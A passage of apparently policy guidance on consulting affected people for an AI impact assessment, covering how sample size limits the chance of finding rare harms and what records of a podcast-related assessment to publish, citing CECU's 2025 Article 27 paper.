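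An assessor who follows this rule can stop too early. After consulting fifteen people from one position, the assessor still has a 21% chance of missing a harm that one in ten people in that position would name. With only five people from a new position, the assessor is more likely than not to miss a harm that one in ten people there would name. For a system that could kill someone, the assessor should ask for a bigger budget and pay specialists to look for the technical failures that lay panels tend to miss.

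As for what to publish, CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) calls for a record of the discussions and decisions that outsiders can examine. For the podcast, that would include:

- every harm on the list, with the number of people in each position who named it
- the harms that the assessor removed or ranked low, with the reasons and any objections
- the invitation, briefing and questions, and how much participants earned
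- the positions that nobody on the panel represented
- who made the final decision, what changed because of the panel, and which requests the publisher refused.

A detailed story could identify a source who has already been misquoted, so participants should approve any passage that describes their own experience. The assessor should also publish a date, perhaps a year after release, for comparing the list of risks with complaints and recorded incidents. Harms that occurred but were not on the list would help the assessor decide whom to invite next time.
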